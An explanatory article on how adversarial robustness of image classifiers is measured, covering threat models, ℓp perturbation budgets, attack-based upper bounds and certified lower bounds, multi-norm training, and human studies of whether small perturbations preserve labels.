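# Measuring adversarial robustness: input distances, adaptive attacks and proofs

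## What does a claim of adversarial robustness say?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. An altered input that produces a wrong output is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is usually slight. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice, but spam filters and malware detectors showed the same weakness earlier. Researchers usually report robustness as one percentage, which means little unless the reader also knows what the attacker could do and how hard anyone looked for failures.

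### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. An image is represented as a list of numbers, x, with one number for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network with weights θ turns x into one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit.

The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label y. It is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all its confidence to y, and large when it assigns most of it to another label. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker leaves θ alone and computes the gradient with respect to the image x instead. For each colour value in the image, this gradient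 gives the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises. Each change can be small because thousands of them add up.

Most of the evidence comes from three public collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, with 600 images per class. The commonly used version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, and researchers typically resize them to 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker can therefore change 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image and about 150,000 in a resized ImageNet image. Some early experiments used MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits.

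### The discovery of adversarial examples

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get spam past linear filters and leave the message readable. Attacks on nonlinear classifiers came later. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes an attack that uses gradient descent to lower the classifier's "malicious" score while keeping the altered input within a set distance of the original. One target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted about 100 keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to defeat a linear classifier.

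Neural networks seemed to hold up much better in the same test because their score was nearly flat over large regions, where the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the altered file towards known legitimate ones, the search moved again and evasion became far more common. The networks had been about that easy to evade all along, or easier.

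The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They looked for the smallest change r, measured as straight-line distance, that makes a network assign the image x + r to a chosen wrong class. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images barely readable but left the network with 51% accuracy, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Some also caused errors in models other than the one they were made for, between 2% and 87% of the time depending on the pair of models.

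### The threat model

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may do anything, since the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because a claim without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

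The attacker's goal may be to cause any error at all (an untargeted attack) or to produce one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the main concern is malware classified as harmless, since few attackers want a harmless program to be flagged. The attacker can usually change the input only by a limited amount. The altered input x′ must satisfy D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is some distance and ε is the perturbation budget. This limit is based on the assumption that a small enough change leaves the true class the same, so a change of answer must be a mistake. For images, D is nearly always one of the ℓp norms, a family of size measures for the perturbation x′ − x. A common choice for CIFAR-10 allows every colour value to move by at most 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale.

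The stated limits also apply to anyone trying to refute the claim. If a defence claims to withstand perturbations up to 1.5 in straight-line distance, an adversarial example that is small only by another measure may show that the defence has little practical use, but Carlini and colleagues hold that it does not break the claim.

The convention for what an attacker is assumed to know comes from cryptography. Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Researchers therefore evaluate a defence with white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker, who sees only outputs, can do, so robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks. A defence may still keep some secrets, but Carlini and colleagues ask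 that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh random numbers drawn for each input meet these conditions, but one fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Secrecy can still help in practice. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied attackers who cannot access the target model and prepare their adversarial examples on a substitute. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers did better when the substitute and the target were either both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, a mismatched substitute reduced the damage by an average of at least 49 percentage points against undefended targets and at least 4.6 against defended ones. A company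 may therefore benefit from not disclosing whether it has hardened its model. But this benefit is a property of the deployment and disappears if the information leaks, which is a good reason to leave it out of a measurement of the model.

### From two formulas to one curve

With the threat model fixed, there are two standard ways to define how robust a classifier f is. One is the expected worst-case loss within the budget:

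$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

For each input, take the permitted alteration that does the most harm, record the loss there, and average over inputs. The other is the expected minimum distance to an error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')\ne y} D(x,x')\Big]$$

Here the budget is gone. For each input, find the nearest point that the model gets wrong and record how far away it is.

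Robust accuracy follows from either. In the worst-case formula, let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The maximum is then 1 exactly when an error lies within reach, so the average is the share of inputs that an ideal attacker can spoil, and robust accuracy is one minus that share. In the minimum-distance formula, write d*(x) for the distance from x to the nearest error, with d*(x) = 0 if the model already gets x wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs with d*(x) > ε:

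$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{x : d^{*}(x)>\varepsilon\}$$

The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε. It starts at clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly, and never rises as ε grows. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) instead define the curve as error against ε, so theirs starts at the ordinary error rate and rises.

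Suppose a test set has five images whose distances to the nearest error are 0, 1, 3, 5 and 10. Clean accuracy is 80%. At a budget of 4, only the last two images are still classified correctly, so robust accuracy is 40%. The mean distance is 3.8, which is also the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. In general, robust accuracy at a stated budget is one point on this curve, and the expected minimum distance is the area under it.

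A single point on a robustness curve can mislead, because the curves of two models may cross, and the model that is more robust at a small budget is then less robust at a larger one. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) therefore recommends robustness curves as the standard tool for comparison. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 models using straight-line distance and found that 17 of them moved by at least five places as the budget changed.

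### Upper and lower bounds

Both formulas contain an exact maximum or minimum over a vast set of altered images, which usually can't be computed for networks of useful size. Researchers approximate it by running an attack, an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. If the attack finds an error at distance d(x), the nearest error is at that distance or closer, so d(x) ≥ d*(x). Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the measured curve lies on or above the true one. A better attack can only lower the measured accuracy.

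A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that image, since anyone can feed it the altered image and see the wrong answer. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust. There may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have been poor, as it was for the neural networks in the PDF experiment. Scionis and colleagues point out that readers can't tell a strong defence from a weak attack by the resulting percentage alone.

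Nor does a large number of random trials help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. The chance that a million random trials contain at least one failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^{6}}\approx 0.0009995,$$

just under 0.1%. Even odds of seeing a single failure would take about 700 million trials. Someone who measures average performance needs only a few hundred or thousand samples, because rare failures barely move an average. To an attacker, who chooses the input, the rarity of a failure is no obstacle if there is a way to search for it.

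A bound from below requires a proof. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance changes the model's answer on a given input. The share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that carry a certificate at distance ε, the certified accuracy, cannot exceed the true robust accuracy:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\rho(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

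If proofs show that a model is robust on 40% of the test images at some budget, and it still classifies 60% correctly under the best attack, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. For the remaining 20% of the images, nobody knows whether a successful attack exists within that budget. Carlini and colleagues stress that each proof concerns a particular input, so proofs for a test set prove nothing about a new image.

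Most published claims rest on the upper bound alone. Carlini and colleagues wrote that, up to 2019, other researchers quickly showed that most proposed defences had been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. They counted about one paper re-examining old defences for every ten proposing new ones.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best against such re-examination is also the most widely studied one. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small digit classifier, but finding them was slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), called the procedure impractical for that reason. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,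 gave it the form that later work builds on:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

S is the set of permitted perturbations. The attacker solves the inner maximization, which gives the same worst-case loss as before, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. For each batch of training images, the algorithm first attacks the current network using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and projects the perturbation back into S after each one. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

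If training could drive the true inner maximum close to zero, the model would be robust by definition. But PGD only approximates that maximum, so training with it doesn't prove that the finished model is robust. Mądry and colleagues argued that the approximation is good. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist, but conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find maxima much higher than PGD's.

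Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy for the most robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 budget on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The model therefore misclassifies 6.4% of the test images without an attack, and AutoAttack causes it to misclassify about another 18%. AutoAttack found no adversarial example for the remaining 75.28%, but a stronger attack could still lower that number.

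## Which norm and which bound should limit the attacker?

The 75.28% robust accuracy on RobustBench was measured against attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8/255. The same model may score far lower under another limit. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know what the limit permits and why researchers chose it.

### Four ways to measure a change

Let δ = x′ − x be the perturbation of an image with d colour values. For p ≥ 1, its ℓp norm is

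$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The ℓp norm of a perturbation is the sum of the sizes of all the changes when p = 1, and straight-line length when p = 2. As p grows, the largest change dominates, and the limit, ℓ∞, is the size of that change. ℓ0 is the number of values that change. It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every change doesn't double the count.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can alter every value in the picture, but each only a little, so the change looks like faint noise. An ℓ0 budget limits the attacker to a few places but lets them take any colour. (Work on ℓ0 attacks often counts pixels, so altering all three colour values of a pixel counts as one change.) The attacker can spread the change or concentrate it under either an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, but the trade-off differs. Changing one value by 0.5 uses as much ℓ1 budget as changing 50 values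 by 0.01 each, and as much ℓ2 budget as changing 2,500 values by 0.01 each, because ℓ2 adds up squares.

Two chains of inequalities connect the norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\|\delta\|_1,\qquad \|\delta\|_1\le\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2\le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The left chain becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right chain when every value changes by the same amount. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.4. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.0314, therefore permits an ℓ2 length of up to 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74 and an ℓ1 total of up to about 96. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 permits a change of about 2.3/255 in every value, or 0.5 in a single value. The table adds the usual ℓ1 budget of 12 and an attacker who may change 20 pixels by any amount.

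| Budget on a CIFAR-10 image | Largest single change | Largest ℓ2 length | Largest ℓ1 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| ℓ2 of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| ℓ1 of 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| 20 whole pixels | 1 | 7.75 | 60 |

None of the three customary budgets contains another, so robustness under one doesn't imply robustness under the others. The inequalities imply that a proof covering every ℓ2 change up to 0.5 also covers every ℓ1 change up to 0.5 and every ℓ∞ change up to 2.3/255, but these ℓ1 and ℓ∞ limits are far below the customary ones.

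The same ℓ∞ budget also permits a larger ℓ2 length on a larger image. On a resized ImageNet image, a budget of 4/255 permits an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, although each value may move only half as far as in the CIFAR-10 test.

### Where the customary budgets came from

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to 8/255 and their MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3. They wanted the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity between images, but they did not base either limit on a measurement of it. Other values were used for a while. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), for example, used 4/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.314 on CIFAR-10.

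The bounds settled when Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, fixed an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 and an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 for both CIFAR datasets, and an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 for ImageNet. They justified these values only briefly, relying on thresholds from the literature that earlier researchers had chosen so that the true label should stay the same. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a rigorous reason for the common ℓ∞ value of 0.03, found none, and suspected that the choice was purely empirical.

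Some evidence indicates where a budget becomes too large. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. On CIFAR-10 the limit is much lower. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) judged by eye that PGD perturbations become visible beyond 16/255 and severely alter the class beyond 30/255. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* uses an ℓ∞ budget of 0.125 (about 32/255) and an ℓ2 budget of 4.7 for its illustrations, and describes perturbations of that size as large enough to truly change the class.

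These judgements are informal, but they agree, and 8/255 is about a quarter of the size at which the label becomes doubtful. This supports 8/255 as a safe choice, though 6/255 or 12/255 would also be safe by the same standard. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is even more cautious, at about a ninth of the corresponding limit, so the two customary budgets are not equally demanding versions of one test. Researchers have better evidence on the separate question of whether a person sees the same thing after a small change.

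### Training against one norm, attack under another

Scionis and colleagues attacked each model under every norm, regardless of which norm it was trained against. The table gives the accuracy of five of the CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 test images, at the usual budgets and under their largest attack ensemble.

| Norm used in training | Accuracy at ℓ1 of 12 | Accuracy at ℓ2 of 0.5 | Accuracy at ℓ∞ of 8/255 |
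|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 10.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| ℓ0 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The ℓ∞-trained model resists ℓ2 attacks well but fails badly against ℓ1 attacks. The conversions explain part of this. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, if spread out, stays well inside the region that the model trained on, while an ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker change twelve values all the way from 0 to 1, which ℓ∞ training never includes. The models also differ in age and training recipe, so the table can't show which norm is best to train against, or whether training against three norms is worse than training against ℓ2 alone.

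Models trained against the same norm also differ in how much of their robustness carries over to other norms. Of two ImageNet models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, one kept 29.7% accuracy at an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 but only 1.0% at an ℓ2 bound of 3, while the other kept 51.3% and 31.3% at the same bounds.

Sparse attacks show the largest gap. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes an attack that can change up to 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The attack left five ℓ∞-trained models with 3.1% to 8.5% accuracy and four ℓ2-trained models with 6.4% to 11.8%. Two models trained against sparse attacks kept 34.8% and 58.0% accuracy.

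Measurements under the less studied norms are also harder to trust, because the attacks are less mature. Repainting a pixel is too large a change for the gradient to predict its effect well. On nine defended CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of repainting one pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. The new attack therefore uses the gradient to propose pixels but keeps a change only if it brings the model closer to an error. An older attack that follows the gradient at every step left the two sparse-trained models with 75% to 84% accuracy, so anyone who relied on it alone would have greatly overestimated their robustness.

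Something similar had happened earlier on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues reported that their ℓ∞-trained network also resisted ℓ2 changes, with good accuracy even at a length of 4.5. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network of the same design and found 11.3% accuracy at a length of 2. Its first layer had learned to filter out pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are black, and an ℓ∞ attack could not raise them above the threshold. An ℓ2 attack could, but the gradient at a black pixel was zero, so PGD, which relies on gradients, missed errors that gradient-free attacks found.

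Even with the norm and budget fixed, perturbations can take different shapes. ℓ1 attacks tend to concentrate on a few values, so people often think of them as sparse. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested whether they need this concentration by keeping the ℓ1 budget fixed (4 for CIFAR images, 20 for ImageNet) and capping the change to each value. In all 18 combinations of three attacks and six undefended models, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success, with a median of 97%. The attacks spread the same total change over more values. The tightest of these caps was 2/255, which requires an attacker to change at least 510 values to spend a budget of 4. Results varied more for adversarially trained models, so no single cap suits all of them.

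The search algorithm also affects the shape of the perturbation. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared an ℓ1 attack with a different algorithm run at p = 1.01, and which one produced sparser changes depended on the measure of sparsity. An ℓ1 evaluation therefore tests robustness to a limited total amount of change, and it can't replace a test in which the attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount.

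### Defending against several norms at once

If no single norm is enough, a defender might ask for robustness under all of them. The usual threat model is the union, where the attacker picks whichever norm works best for each image and stays within that norm's budget. Separate scores don't determine accuracy under the union. Suppose a model has 70% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 65% under ℓ1 attacks. Its union accuracy is 65% if every image that fails under ℓ∞ also fails under ℓ1, and 35% if no image fails under both. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) measures the trade-off between norms by the error under the union.

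Tramèr and Boneh proved that the trade-off can be unavoidable. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1, and one feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀. Each of d other features is weakly predictive and normally distributed with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. If d = 10,000 and α = 2, then η = 0.02. A classifier that adds up the weak features is then right about 98% of the time, because their sum has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100.

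An ℓ∞ attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η = 0.04 moves that mean to −200y, which makes the classifier wrong about 98% of the time. The same shift has an ℓ1 distance of 400. But an attacker limited to an ℓ1 distance of 2 can flip x₀ from +1 to −1, which no small ℓ∞ change can do. A classifier must therefore rely on x₀ to resist the ℓ∞ attacker but ignore it to resist the ℓ1 attacker. Tramèr and Boneh showed that for every classifier, the average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least one half, no better than always giving the same answer. They caution that real data are far more complicated.

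Their experiments found a milder conflict than the theorem might suggest. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1, a network trained against ℓ∞ alone kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 16.4% under the union of the two attacks. A network trained on whichever attack did more damage to each image kept 61.1% under the union. At best, they could have hoped for 66.2%, the accuracy under ℓ1 of a network trained against ℓ1 alone. Defending against both norms therefore lowered accuracy by about five points.

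Training against several norms also takes more computing time. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that training on the worst of three norms takes nearly three times as long as ordinary adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) merges the three attacks into one that chooses the most damaging norm at every step, which takes about twice as long as ordinary adversarial training. The 2021 paper instead briefly fine-tunes a classifier already robust in one norm.

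Proofs of robustness under one norm don't easily carry over to another either. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) reports results for an MNIST network trained both for provable ℓ1 robustness and adversarially against ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ∞ attacks caused errors on only 9.4% of the test images, but the method could not prove ℓ∞ robustness for any test image.

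The union still leaves out attackers who combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both ℓ∞ noise and small rotations and shifts, and its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker could use only one of them. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine a reduced rotation with reduced noise. *RAMP* (2024) uses union accuracy as its main measure, but also tests models on attacks absent from training and on ordinary image corruptions.

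### Should a norm limit the attacker at all?

Carlini and colleagues defend norm bounds as a research tool but concede that they are "highly limited" as a description of real threats. A norm bound is precise, so two groups can test the same claim, and it makes robustness possible to compute in principle. Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules. Croce and colleagues similarly call robustness to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient.

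The objection to such a bound is that hardly any real attacker has to obey it. Someone who disguises malware needs the program to keep working but has no reason to keep the change small. Someone who wants to get an image past a filter can rotate it, crop it or choose another image. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, the accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 71.0% to 8.7% once the attacker could also choose rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels.

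The argument from failure also depends on the realistic attacker being able to make such small changes. Carlini and colleagues themselves note that most research assumes direct control over every pixel value. An attacker who uploads a file has that control, but one who holds a printed sign in front of a camera does not. Low accuracy at 8/255 is therefore good evidence of a real weakness to the uploader, but high accuracy at 8/255 is not good evidence of safety from either attacker.

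None of this refutes a claim that states its bound. But Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to justify any norm bound they set and, if they present a defence as general, to also test it against rotations, corruptions and random noise.

Opinions differ on how far a benchmark should go beyond the declared bound. Croce and colleagues test each model under the threat model it was trained for, and one of their criticisms of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, is that it did not. Scionis and colleagues rank every model under all four norms. Testing only the declared norm is fair to the defence's developers, but it shows each model under the norm that suits it best. The ℓ∞-trained model in the table above scores 67.8% at 8/255, but 10.4% is the relevant figure for anyone who expects an attacker to make a few large changes.

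## Does a small distance mean that a person sees the same thing?

A budget such as 8/255 works only if every image within it keeps its true label. For photographs, the true label is the one people would give, so this is an assumption about human vision. If the budget allows changes that alter what the picture shows, a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer. The budget may also exclude changes that don't affect the true label, so a robustness test never tries them.

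### How norms and eyes disagree

If a handwritten 1 is a white stroke two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall on a black background, moving it one pixel to the right turns one column of 20 pixels black and another white. Everyone would still read a 1. But the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is √40 ≈ 6.3, more than three times the distance at which Tramèr and Boneh broke an MNIST network.

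Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, illustrate the opposite failure, in which a small distance changes what a person sees. Replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same ℓ2 size is imperceptible. Any photograph of a small object has this problem, because covering the object changes few pixels.

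People can also choose the closest image themselves. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) describes an attack that generates up to 20 candidate images per round and asks a person to pick those most like the original. The next round starts from the chosen images. About ten of these questions were enough to find a misclassified image. Different participants made similar choices, which could differ from a ranking by ℓ1 distance. The attack also fooled networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes.

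### When the label changes and the answer does not

An invariance-based adversarial example reverses the usual kind: the true label changes and the model's answer stays the same.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea with an invertible network, whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its full output. Only 1,000 of the output values served as ImageNet class scores. The researchers combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining values from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. A gradient-based version of the attack had the same effect on a standard network. Neither attack limited the size of the change, so the results did not contradict any claim about robustness within a distance budget.

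*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows that a change within the allowed distance can alter which digit a person sees. For example, a digit classifier might first turn every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is below or above 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so an ℓ∞ change of 0.4 rarely affects the result, and the classifier is very robust by the usual definition. But an attacker can add grey strokes with a value of 0.4 that turn a 1 into a 4 for any human reader, while the classifier turns these strokes black and still outputs 1.

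Tramèr and colleagues turned this into a general argument. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change to image x that changes its true label. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than every image with a different label. If a distance is not aligned, some images beyond ε\*(x) still have the original label. No choice of budget then removes both kinds of error, because a model that is robust only up to ε\*(x) may get those images wrong, while a model that is robust beyond ε\*(x) must give the original label to at least one image whose label has changed.

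A better distance would help, but a perfectly aligned one is out of reach in practice. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image, since each new image would be closest to the example of its own class. Building it is therefore as hard as solving the classification task. This argument doesn't rule out a distance that is good enough at small budgets.

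Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST digits to see whether existing models make the second kind of error. For each digit, their algorithm searched slightly rotated and shifted training images of other classes for the most similar one, and moved the digit towards it within the budget. Forty people labelled the results. At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 21 of the 100 digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and for 37 at a budget of 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand at a budget of 0.4, with a success rate of 88%.

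On digits that people labelled differently after a change of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.3 never did. These percentages are rough because the comparison includes only about a fifth of the altered digits. But in a separate series of networks, agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and even budgets below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

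The developers of one target model had proved that it gives the original label on 87% of MNIST test images under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same, and at this budget the original label is sometimes wrong for the altered image.

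Such models still score well on ordinary test data because some features are both very robust and misleading. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST and hardly changes under ℓ∞ noise, but people don't recognise an 8 that way. Training on rotated and shifted digits as well as noisy ones made the models' labels closer to people's, though models trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

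### How many CIFAR-10 labels change at 8/255?

Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are very large, and researchers use them only on MNIST. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) directly estimated how many CIFAR-10 test images an attack with the customary budget can alter so much that people no longer see the labelled object.

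They ran AutoAttack on their best network, which kept 73.71% accuracy, and saved the 2,629 altered images (out of 10,000) that the network misclassified. GPT-4 and three members of the research team assigned each altered image to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people also labelled the unaltered versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%.

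Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. They required high confidence in the second case because people often guess correctly when unsure. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727, about 7% of the whole test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network, typically because the picture now seemed to show a different animal, while the rest showed nothing clearly.

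The published average human accuracy on the full set of altered images is 90.46%. This figure assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, which nobody checked. The three people averaged about 1,675 correct answers on the other 2,629, and (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 gives 90.46%. Any human errors among the 7,371 would lower the figure. It also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network and not the people. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the 2,629 images correctly, which gives 85.31% under the same assumption.

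The study also produced a second estimate by a different route. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic images of varying number and quality, and fitted the loss under attack to a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the resources used in training. For training images of perfect quality it reduces to

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

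where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. They estimated E at 0.48 and found that accuracy under a PGD attack was close to 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. Unlimited resources would therefore give 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 0.90, or 90%, almost exactly the human figure.

The match is suggestive, but its precision is partly luck, since another of Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas puts E at 0.52, which by the same conversion gives about 87%. The limit is also an extrapolation, since they estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors. The human figure also depends on which network the attack targets. They cite earlier evidence that attacks on more robust networks fool people more easily, so attacking a more robust one might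 produce more invalid images.

The count of 727 is uncertain because it relies on only three people, all from the research team. The study still shows that a change of 8/255 is less safe than judgements by eye suggested, which put the size at which people may see something different at around 30/255. Those judgements were about images in general, while an attack on a whole test set also includes images that were almost ambiguous to begin with. A perfect score on the original test would require a model to name objects that people can't see. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

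### Measuring movement instead of brightness

Other distances try to follow human vision more closely. The Wasserstein distance treats an image as a pile of brightness and asks how much work it takes to rearrange one pile into another. In 2019 Wong, Schmidt and Kolter proposed it as a limit for attackers. Scale both images so that their pixel values add up to 1, let C_ij be the distance between pixel positions i and j, and let Π_ij be the amount of brightness moved from i to j. Then

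$$W(x,x')=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}$$

where the amounts leaving each pixel add up to its value in x and the amounts arriving add up to its value in x′.

Moving the digit 1 from the earlier example by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, and moving it by five pixels gives 5. The ℓ2 distance rises from 6.3 to 8.9 once the old and new strokes no longer overlap, then stays at 8.9 however far the stroke moves. But a small Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee that a person sees the same thing either. Moving a little ink a short way can close the open top of a handwritten 4 and make it a 9.

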